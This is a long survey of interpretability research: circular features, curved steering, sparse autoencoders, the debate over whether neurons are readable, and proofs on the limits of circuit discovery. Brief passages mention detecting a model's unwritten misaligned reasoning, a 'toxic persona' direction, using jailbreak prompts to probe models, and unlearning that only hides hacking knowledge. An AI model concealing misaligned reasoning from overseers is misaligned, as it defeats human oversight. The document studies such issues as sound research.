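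Real text roughly fits the assumption. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) counted words in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The interval between two months explained 87% of the variation in how often they occurred together. The embeddings matched the predicted circles with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled month names. The paper also extends the theory to other symmetries, including those of musical chords and of stars on the celestial sphere.

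Karkada and colleagues removed the counts of months occurring with other months, the most obvious source of the circle, and the embeddings still formed a circle in the right order. The circle remained because many other words are seasonal, and how often each month occurs near those words determines its position. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December", and "beach" near "August".

The proofs apply to word embeddings, and the evidence that they extend to large language models is that the shapes closely resemble each other. Still, the explanation shows why GPT-2 can have the circle even though it cannot do the sums. A model can acquire a shape that is present in its data, whether or not any later calculation needs that shape. The circle in the small addition network, by contrast, came from the task.

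### Steering around the curve

Adding a steering vector moves an activation in a straight line, so if the natural activations lie on a curve, steering moves the activation off the curve. On a circle of seven equally spaced days, for example, the midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre. No day's activation is near that point, and the path doesn't pass through Tuesday or Wednesday.

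Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth curve through Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for each answer, then moved the activation either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the probability shifted from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. On the straight path, it jumped between days that were not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. Across days, months, letters and ages, the straight paths also produced outputs that were, on average, 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as those produced by the curved paths.

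The effect was easier to see in a network trained to predict video of a small car in a valley. Steering along the network's curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump to its destination. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that, in tests on artificial data, the advantage of a curved path grew with the curvature.

Ordinary steering sometimes produces incoherent text, and Wurgaft and colleagues suggest this may be because it treats curved spaces as flat. They have not shown this for the cases that matter most in practice, such as refusal and sycophancy, which they list among the concepts still to test. Their tasks had a known order and one-token answers, and they changed the activations in layer 28 of 32, after most of the computation was done.

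### Seven days with nothing between them

That choice of layer affects the result. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activation around the same circle in layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly between one day and the next. Late in the network, a smooth change in activations almost directly produces a smooth change in probabilities, whatever the earlier layers do. Wurgaft and colleagues' smooth transitions therefore do not show that the positions between two days have any meaning in the model.

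Points between two days on the circle don't seem to represent the time of day, which would be their most obvious meaning. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Tuesday" shifts the activation slightly towards Monday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but found shifts of similar size with phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy". They then used sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for the day halfway to its neighbour. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

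When a sentence was vague about the day, the activation moved towards the centre while staying in line with one of the days, so uncertainty between two days did not fill the gap either. After the researchers subtracted the shift that each context gives to all seven days, activations from thousands of web excerpts formed seven clusters.

The paper concludes that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. It is cautious about the sensitivity evidence because the day names themselves contribute to that sensitivity. It also tests only one circle. Days are discrete, while a character count has far more values with smaller steps between them, so the weekday result does not settle whether the character-count curve is continuous. The result does show that a smooth line fitted through a set of averages can include positions the model never uses.

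### What remains of the linear hypothesis

The claim that every feature is one-dimensional is false if the circles and the counting curve are features, and the interventions are a good reason to think they are. The claim that the state is a sum of a few features holds up better. Engels and colleagues propose a revised version that keeps the sum but lets each feature occupy a small space of its own, such as a line or a plane.

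Even curved features are linear in one sense. A circle lies in a flat plane, so two directions are enough to read, remove or rewrite it. Researchers used ordinary linear algebra for nearly all the experiments on circular features. A single direction doesn't capture the order of the values or the distances between them, so a probe can score well while steering along a straight path still goes wrong. These results don't overturn the findings about single directions, such as those for misalignment. Nobody has shown that those features are curved, though few people have checked.

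### The shapes that researchers knew to look for

Days, months, years, ages, letters, numbers and positions in a line all have an order that people knew in advance. The method partly explains why the examples are of this kind. Researchers need a list of values to average activations by value, and Wurgaft and colleagues also needed to know the order of the values before they could fit their curves. Gurnee and colleagues write that the geometric approach is straightforward for known, continuous quantities but hard to apply to more complex concepts. Goodfire says its researchers would not have found the addition mechanism without earlier work on how models represent numbers.

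Prior knowledge can also mislead. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand line breaking with probes alone and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They had not thought to separate the current count from the width of the line, and had not expected the width to be stored only at line breaks. They made progress after examining a dictionary of learned features and finding ten that were each active over a different range of counts. High dimension was a minor obstacle by comparison, since the curve needed only six dimensions once they knew what to average.

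Engels and colleagues made the broadest attempt to search without a list of concepts to look for. They sorted GPT-2's dictionary into 1,000 groups and scored each one by how hard it was to split into simpler features. The groups for days, months and years were among the top 28, but the researchers found few others they could interpret. They could not say whether such features are rare, whether their method missed them, or whether most have more than two dimensions. Some of the high-scoring groups they could not interpret may represent concepts that people have no name for.

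## Surveys of neurons and learned features in large models

To survey a network, researchers take every unit of one kind, record which inputs activate it and try to describe what it does. Because they do not need to start from a list of known concepts, such as the months, they may find concepts they had not thought to look for. Neurons are the obvious units to survey, since every network comes with a complete set. But for years most researchers believed that the neurons of large models were too confusing, so they trained dictionaries of directions and surveyed those instead. In 2026 several groups argued that this belief was largely mistaken.

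### Neurons with several apparent jobs

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so knowing that it is active reveals little about what the network has detected. Anthropic's 2023 announcement *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

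Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) describes two early surveys of neurons, both with discouraging results. In one, a person scored neurons from a small Anthropic model from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The other was an automated survey at OpenAI, which Cammarata had started. By its most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

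The leading explanation was superposition, the overlapping storage that toy networks learn, which would make each neuron respond to many features. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one possible explanation for it. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and represents two features, French text along the direction (1, 1) and legal text along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the layer stores the features without overlap, yet each neuron responds to both.

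### Training a dictionary

If features lie along directions that don't match the neurons, researchers have to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool that revealed the "toxic persona" direction in GPT-4o, does this while learning to rewrite the activations at one point in a network, $x$. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the first step as

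$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Each number in $f$ is the strength of one dictionary entry. The function $g$ is traditionally a ReLU. The SAE then adds up the entries' directions, $d_i$, in those amounts to get a reconstruction, $\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i f_i d_i$. In the standard version, training reduces

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

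The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the real activations. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes the total strength of the entries, which pushes the SAE to use only a few at a time. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the SAE should find. They name each entry afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

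*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) showed that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could work on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal strength, Claude described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to flattery, deception and mistakes in computer code.

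### What a dictionary leaves out or breaks up

The reconstructions in *Scaling Monosemanticity* explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, which left up to 35% unexplained. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. When researchers trace a computation through an SAE, they have to include the unexplained part as an error term that nobody can interpret.

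The penalty causes some of the error. Suppose an activation consists of one feature with strength $a$. The SAE's estimate of that strength is the $f$ that minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is $a - \lambda/2$. The estimate is therefore too low even when the SAE has learned exactly the right direction.

A larger dictionary can reduce the error but tends to split entries into narrower ones. An entry for mathematical text might become separate entries for algebra and geometry and then, as the dictionary grows, for particular kinds of equation. The number of entries depends partly on the size the researchers chose, so it is not a count of the model's concepts.

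Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents animals along a direction $a$ and marks elephants by adding a perpendicular direction $e$, so a text about an elephant produces $a + e$. A dictionary containing $a$ and $e$ needs two entries to represent this, with strengths that add up to 2. A dictionary containing $a$ and the combined direction $(a+e)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only one entry, with a strength of 1.41. Both reconstruct $a + e$ perfectly, but the second incurs a smaller penalty. Its "animal" entry is active on texts about every animal except elephants, so someone using it as an animal detector would miss every elephant despite getting excellent results on most tests.

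The same penalty also leads the SAE to split a curved feature into several entries. Suppose activations lie on a circle of radius 1. Two perpendicular directions and their opposites can rebuild every point, with strengths that add up to 1.27 on average. Twelve directions spaced like the hours on a clock face can also rebuild every point, using two neighbours at a time, and their strengths add up to only 1.02. The penalty therefore favours twelve separate entries for one circular feature. Neighbouring entries still have similar directions, with a cosine of 0.87, and Engels and colleagues found the calendar circles by grouping entries this way. But a researcher who reads the entries one at a time sees twelve apparently independent features.

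These surveys assume that the strength of a direction measures the intensity of one concept, and that the model combines concepts by adding their directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that made a model do a different task when added at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered a model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. The experiment shows that a model's response to a direction can change completely with the direction's strength, so a name that fits a feature at one strength may not fit it at another. It does not show that a model's own features behave this way, because Hewitt searched for vectors that would.

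Even a perfect dictionary would not make the weights easy to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that features must still pass through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features. Their directions therefore overlap, and the calculated effect of one feature on another can be large even when the model never uses the two together. In 4,096 dimensions, a feature with a random direction would overlap by more than 0.078 with about 17 others in a dictionary of 30 million, just by chance. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the two features were never active together.

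### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In 2025 researchers tested whether SAEs reveal what a model has learned by training them on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. The usual summary scores, which measure how well the SAE reconstructs the activations and how well automated descriptions fit its entries, were often about as good as for trained models. Good scores alone therefore don't show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

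A random network still turns the word "Tuesday" into similar activations each time it appears. An SAE can find a direction for those activations, and a description such as "the word Tuesday" will fit it very well. The structure may already exist in the text and be mostly preserved by the random layers, or the random layers may add some. In either case, a good score can reflect something other than what the model learned in training.

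Some SAE features from trained models clearly depend on learned computation, since a random network could not have a feature that makes it speak as if it were a bridge. But the experiment shows that researchers cannot use an average score to determine how many such features there are.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) extends the warning to other methods, including probes and even some experiments that intervene on activations. The title refers to a neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. When they didn't correct for the large number of measurements, their analysis showed apparent activity in the fish's brain. Researchers can check interpretability methods in a similar way by running them on a network with random weights. Any method that finds convincing explanations there needs a stricter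 test.

### As few neurons as dictionary entries

One argument for dictionaries was that researchers could explain a behaviour with a small circuit of SAE entries but seemed to need a huge number of neurons. Arora and colleagues found that much of this difference came from how earlier work had made the comparison.

They used Llama 3.1 8B and a standard grammar test. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". To check a proposed circuit $C$, the researchers replaced every unit outside it with its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived:

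$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the preference for the correct form, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit replaced by its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. The reverse test removes the circuit and keeps everything else, so a perfect circuit leaves a score of 0.

Earlier comparisons had taken "neurons" to be the numbers a block of neurons adds to the residual stream. A matrix has already mixed the neurons' activations to produce these numbers, and the residual stream has no special axes. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before this mixing, where each axis corresponds to one neuron, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests.

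The researchers also repeated, in Llama, the example in which Claude goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error, because they are part of the original model. Still, finding a small circuit for choosing "are" does not show that each of its neurons has one clear meaning across other texts.

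### The cat and the car revisited

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, went back to the cases that had convinced him and others that single neurons respond to unrelated things. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese article about his essay, reports that the famous neuron for cats and cars seems to detect a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats also activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels push its activation the other way.

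One explanation for the earlier mistake is the way researchers made pictures of what a neuron detects. They started with an image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to increase the neuron's activation. InceptionV1 had been trained on many photographs of cats and dogs, so the procedure tended to add whiskers and fur whatever the neuron actually detected. Cammarata's team kept the procedure closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and also looked at what suppressed each neuron most strongly.

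A second case was a car signal that seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah had presented it in 2020 as evidence that the network stored the car signal among unrelated neurons and recovered it later. The new analysis found that these neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which can be cars as well as dogs. Cammarata also found that nothing later in the network uses the combination of neurons that supposedly held the car signal, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

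Cammarata blames InceptionV1's architecture for the confusing neurons in its last layer. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, his team could easily interpret 99–100% of that layer's neurons. They also reduced a layer of 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten reportedly remained interpretable but covered broader categories. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle. Superposition would instead predict that the network would crowd unrelated features into the ten neurons.

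These results weaken the historical evidence for superposition in image models, but they depend on people judging whether a group of inputs belongs together. "V shape" is a convincing label because it also fits flames and jets of water, which the old description would not have suggested. But a broader label is easier to find once people have seen the inputs, and with only ten neurons to name, they might see a pattern that the network does not use.

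### Counting the jobs of a language model's neurons

Many current language models use neurons with two inputs instead of one. The neuron multiplies them:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,\times\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor works roughly like a gate that opens for some inputs. The second factor can be positive or negative, and so can the activation $a$. Positive and negative activations move the residual stream in opposite directions. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and describe them separately.

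In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with a few small related ones, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2–4% of them. A neuron that responded to recipes with positive activations and to contracts with negative ones would count as two clean poles. This is defensible because the rest of the network can respond differently to the two signs, but it means the 90% can't be compared with older counts of whole neurons.

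The estimate also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata's example is a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", a pattern the team's tool missed because it analyzed only earlier text. Cammarata writes that the exact percentage matters less than why a neuron serves several functions, and that he included a number mainly because early readers wanted one.

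He explains this by a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those, as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

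### Descriptions that have to predict

It is easy to misname a neuron after looking at the texts that activate it most, so *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested names by prediction. Cammarata is one of its five authors, and the paper is a technical companion to his essay. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

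For every token, the researchers kept the strongest activations in the chosen experts and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, for example, this increase would lower the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token by about 6%. This suggests that the model relies mostly on strong activations, which are also the ones people can describe best. However, the average loss can rise this little even if the model does much worse on rare but difficult texts.

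Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes" by which parts of the network caused them and which parts used them. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and described each one, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways.

Given only a description of a neuron, another model could predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternatives were random texts. It could also estimate the neuron's activation on each token. Replacing a neuron's real strong activations with these estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The descriptions could also be used to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

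The last test is the most impressive, because a vague or mistaken description probably wouldn't help anyone beat 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. The 95% is less informative than it looks, partly because a neuron may rarely be active. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages, and the neuron is active in one passage out of 100. In 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly identify 95 of the 100 active ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so only 16% of its positive answers would be right. Random texts are also an easy comparison, since a passage about the *Titanic* is much easier to tell from a tax form than from a passage about another ship.

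Tigges and colleagues claim that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions, which a short description can cover. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, with more than one meaning.

### The same "John" for two reasons

Most early surveys described a neuron by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the model more likely to write "John" in response to both a question about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel (John). The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by these inputs. An automated description of what activates it did not mention the name.

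Shone and Dunlap read these contributions with the Jacobian lens and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. The lens's vocabulary is limited to single tokens, so it could miss a second concept that takes a phrase to express. The figure is also a share of cases rather than neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one subject. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to more than one.

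They also tested two other objections to neurons. The first was that a concept might look different in each layer, so researchers would have to learn a new code every time. Moving neurons' outputs to other layers showed that they keep roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The second was that facts are spread over many neurons. This was true, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. An explanation can therefore be long even if every part is readable.

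### More neurons to read in larger models

The result about removing weak activations came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models and measured the share of neurons each had to keep per token. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose.

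| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Reading a description of each of the 286,000 neurons, at one per second, would take more than three days for a single token. A falling percentage is therefore a poor measure of how much there is to understand. This is consistent with the finding that individual neurons are readable, and explaining one particular choice can take far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 to account for a grammatical choice.

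inneratom-ai also questions the 92.2% figure for the model Tigges and colleagues used. That model has a shared expert that is active for every token, and the original test left it untouched. Counting it raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If the test instead ranks all the active neurons together, 12% are enough. Part of the apparent tidiness may come from the router, too. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective on the tokens that the router sent to them, but looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead. The researchers have not run this check on the model in dispute, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

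### Familiar text and unfamiliar behaviour

Every figure in this debate is an average over some collection of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of text matters because people want to understand models mainly to anticipate bad behaviour in new situations. The post suggests trying nonsense, tokens known to make models malfunction, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The post reports no measurements, but it identifies a real gap, since a description that fits a neuron on ordinary web pages may not fit it on a prompt written by an attacker.

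Other critics doubt that readable neurons would help much even on familiar text. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, says Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. That figure is a judgement, since nobody has defined a unit for measuring such a percentage. But the general objection is sound. Programmers can read every instruction in a large program and still spend weeks looking for a fault. Similarly, the 28 neurons that do most of Llama's addition each have a simple role, but researchers needed a separate investigation to discover how they produce a sum.

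Neurons have proved useful for some practical tasks. In a second article, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on examples. Adding neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. The researchers also examined models that others had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

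Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to establish SAEs, has moved away from trying to break whole models into readable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now focuses more on finding the causes of specific bad behaviour and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down. He attributes the change to the needs of current safety work and does not cite the dispute about neurons as a reason.

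### Where the disagreement lies

Despite titles such as "already clean" and "not already clean", the two sides of the neuron debate agree on several points. Both accept that many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, and that a behaviour usually involves many neurons. Arora and colleagues, like Cammarata, criticise SAEs more harshly than most, but people who use SAEs have documented the same errors, feature splitting and feature absorption.

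Directions also almost certainly overlap in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 in all, and each neuron adds its own vector to a space of 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 vectors per dimension, so they can't all be perpendicular, even if each neuron has a clear job. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the neurons. Her reasons include the noise that interference would cause if it happened everywhere, and the resources that correcting it would probably take.

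The main dispute is whether a neuron's several jobs are an arbitrary collection. If a network combines features only because they rarely occur together, then knowing one of a neuron's jobs gives no clue to the others, and a rare, dangerous one could be anything. If the jobs develop from one another, as Cammarata believes, a researcher who knows the main job has some idea where to look for the rest. Turner and colleagues, writing at Anthropic in August 2026, still treated neurons as polysemantic, with each contributing to several features in a way that depends on the context. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* offers older evidence for that side. It reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier to understand than those based on neurons. AlexNet is even older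 than InceptionV1, so Cammarata's point about outdated architectures could apply to it too.

Recursive generalisation needs a stricter test than it has had. In one illustration, a neuron starts with rapeseed flowers and extends to yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and finally broccoli. Each step is plausible, but with that many steps a person could connect almost any two concepts. A fair test would ask people to predict, from an early stage of training, which concepts a neuron will extend to next, and compare their accuracy with that of guesses about neurons whose roles had been randomly shuffled.

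## Proofs about what cannot be explained efficiently or uniquely

Better experiments could settle much of the dispute over neurons, but computer scientists have also proved theorems about limits on explanation that better experiments would not remove. Each theorem's relevance to a trained language model depends on its assumptions about the network, the question and what counts as an answer.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

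People who want to explain a behaviour usually look for the smallest circuit that produces it, since a smaller circuit leaves less to understand. Suppose a network has 300 parts, and any subset of them counts as a circuit if it still gives the right output when the other parts are turned off. There are $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, subsets. About $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ of them have exactly ten parts, and testing just those at a million per second would take about 44,000 years.

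A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy. A list of 300 names has more than $10^{600}$ possible orders, but a computer can alphabetise it almost instantly without trying them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard, so there is probably no such shortcut that works for every network. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A quick method for any NP-hard problem would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, was still unproven in December 2026.

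The proof turns a known hard problem into a question about circuits. The known problem, called CLIQUE, asks whether a social network contains $k$ people who all know one another. A simple construction shows the idea. Give the neural network one neuron for each person and one for each pair who know each other. On the input in question, every person's neuron is active, and a pair's neuron is active only if the neurons of both its members are. The output neuron fires if at least $k(k-1)/2$ pair neurons are active. That many pairs must involve at least $k$ people, and exactly $k$ people are enough only if they all know one another. If such a group exists, the smallest circuit that makes the output fire therefore has

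$$k + \frac{k(k-1)}{2} + 1$$

neurons, and otherwise it has more. For three mutual acquaintances the number is 7, and without them it is at least 8. Anyone with a quick way to find smallest circuits could therefore solve CLIQUE quickly too.

The theorem covers all networks, including ones constructed to encode a puzzle. Trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier, but the theorem doesn't show whether they do.

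The difficulty also depends on requiring the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues sorted many related problems by difficulty. Some stay hard even if the answer only has to be close to the best one, but others are easy. One easy problem is finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one part it cannot do without. The search starts by listing the 300 parts in any order. Removing none of them preserves the behaviour and removing all of them destroys it, so at some point in the list, removing one more part destroys the behaviour. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in nine tests. A stricter standard is that removing any single part must break the circuit. Removing dispensable parts one by one meets that standard in at most 300 + 299 + … + 1 = 45,150 tests, which is practical if each test is a single run on one input.

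Researchers can therefore find small working circuits without knowing whether smaller ones exist. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons account for Llama's choice between "are" and "is", and they did not need the smallest circuit to learn this. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to combine automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. But trained models may not divide neatly into circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested how well six published circuits preserved the model's behaviour, how localised they were and whether they were minimal. Circuits built into a model by hand met these criteria, while circuits found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

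*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) shows that, under certain assumptions, reverse engineering is undecidable, which means that no procedure can do it in every case, however long it runs. The argument uses Rice's theorem, which says that no general method can decide from a program's code whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. But Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever. A language model predicts each token in a fixed number of steps from an input of limited length, so someone with unlimited time could check every case, and the obstacle is the amount of computation this would take. The paper also describes standard systems that people can reverse engineer.

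### Two correct circuits in one network

Removing parts one by one has another drawback, which is that the order of removal can decide which circuit is left. The two exclusive-or networks, one of which counts inputs while the other takes differences, make this easy to see when a single network contains both:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad h_3 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_4 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

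$$y = h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4$$

The network's answer is "yes" if $y$ is above 0.5. Of the 16 subsets of hidden neurons, six give the right answer for all four inputs. Someone who tries removing $h_1$ first ends up with $h_3$ and $h_4$, and reports that the network takes differences. Someone who starts with $h_4$ ends up with $h_1$ and $h_2$, and reports that it counts. Both circuits have two neurons and fail if either is removed, so preferring the simpler explanation does not decide between them. Switching off either pair alone leaves every answer correct, so ablation misleadingly suggests that neither pair matters.

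Statisticians would say that the explanation is not identifiable, because the available observations do not single out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the paper that recommends checking interpretability methods on random networks, makes this precise. Whoever wants an explanation has to choose a range of questions $q$ about the network, with some probability of asking each, a set of admissible explanations $e$, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The explanation's average error is then

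$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, ignoring harmless differences such as the names of the neurons. In the combined network, this depends on how much people ask:

| Questions asked | Subsets of neurons that match the whole network |
|---|---|
| Yes or no for the four usual inputs | 6 |
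| The same, plus yes or no for the input (2, 0) | 3 |
| The exact value of $y$ for the four usual inputs | 1 |

The two methods contribute equally when one input is on, so only the complete network gives the exact values. Both circuits were present, and it was a mistake to call either one the network's algorithm. When several routes can each produce a behaviour, the paper recommends asking more searching questions, particularly by intervening on activations. When many simple models fit the same limited data, as often happens with probes, it recommends restricting which models are allowed.

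The problem extends beyond one contrived example. The paper cites exhaustive searches that Méloux and colleagues published in 2025, on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Many incompatible circuits reproduced the same behaviour, even among circuits that were faithful and minimal. A single algorithm could also match several different parts of the same network perfectly. Niels and Iván show in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that a circuit can pass widely used tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality while containing a smaller circuit that also passes them.

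Large models also have redundant routes to the same output. Removing one component sometimes changes little because others compensate, which researchers call the hydra effect. But small tasks with yes-or-no answers may have more competing explanations than other tasks do, since four possible inputs can rule out very few. A language model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary on any text, and researchers can intervene anywhere inside it. Nobody knows how many explanations would fit all of that evidence. Researchers should report every explanation that fits, as pollsters report a margin of error, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that most common interpretability tasks, as researchers now set them, cannot single out one explanation.

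### Scoring the inputs

Many people who use machine learning in medicine or finance use feature attribution instead of looking for circuits. It gives each input a score for its contribution to one output. ("Feature" here means an input, such as an applicant's income, rather than something the network represents internally.) Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the case with a baseline, such as an all-black image or the training data. Both are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. They are also linear, so if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

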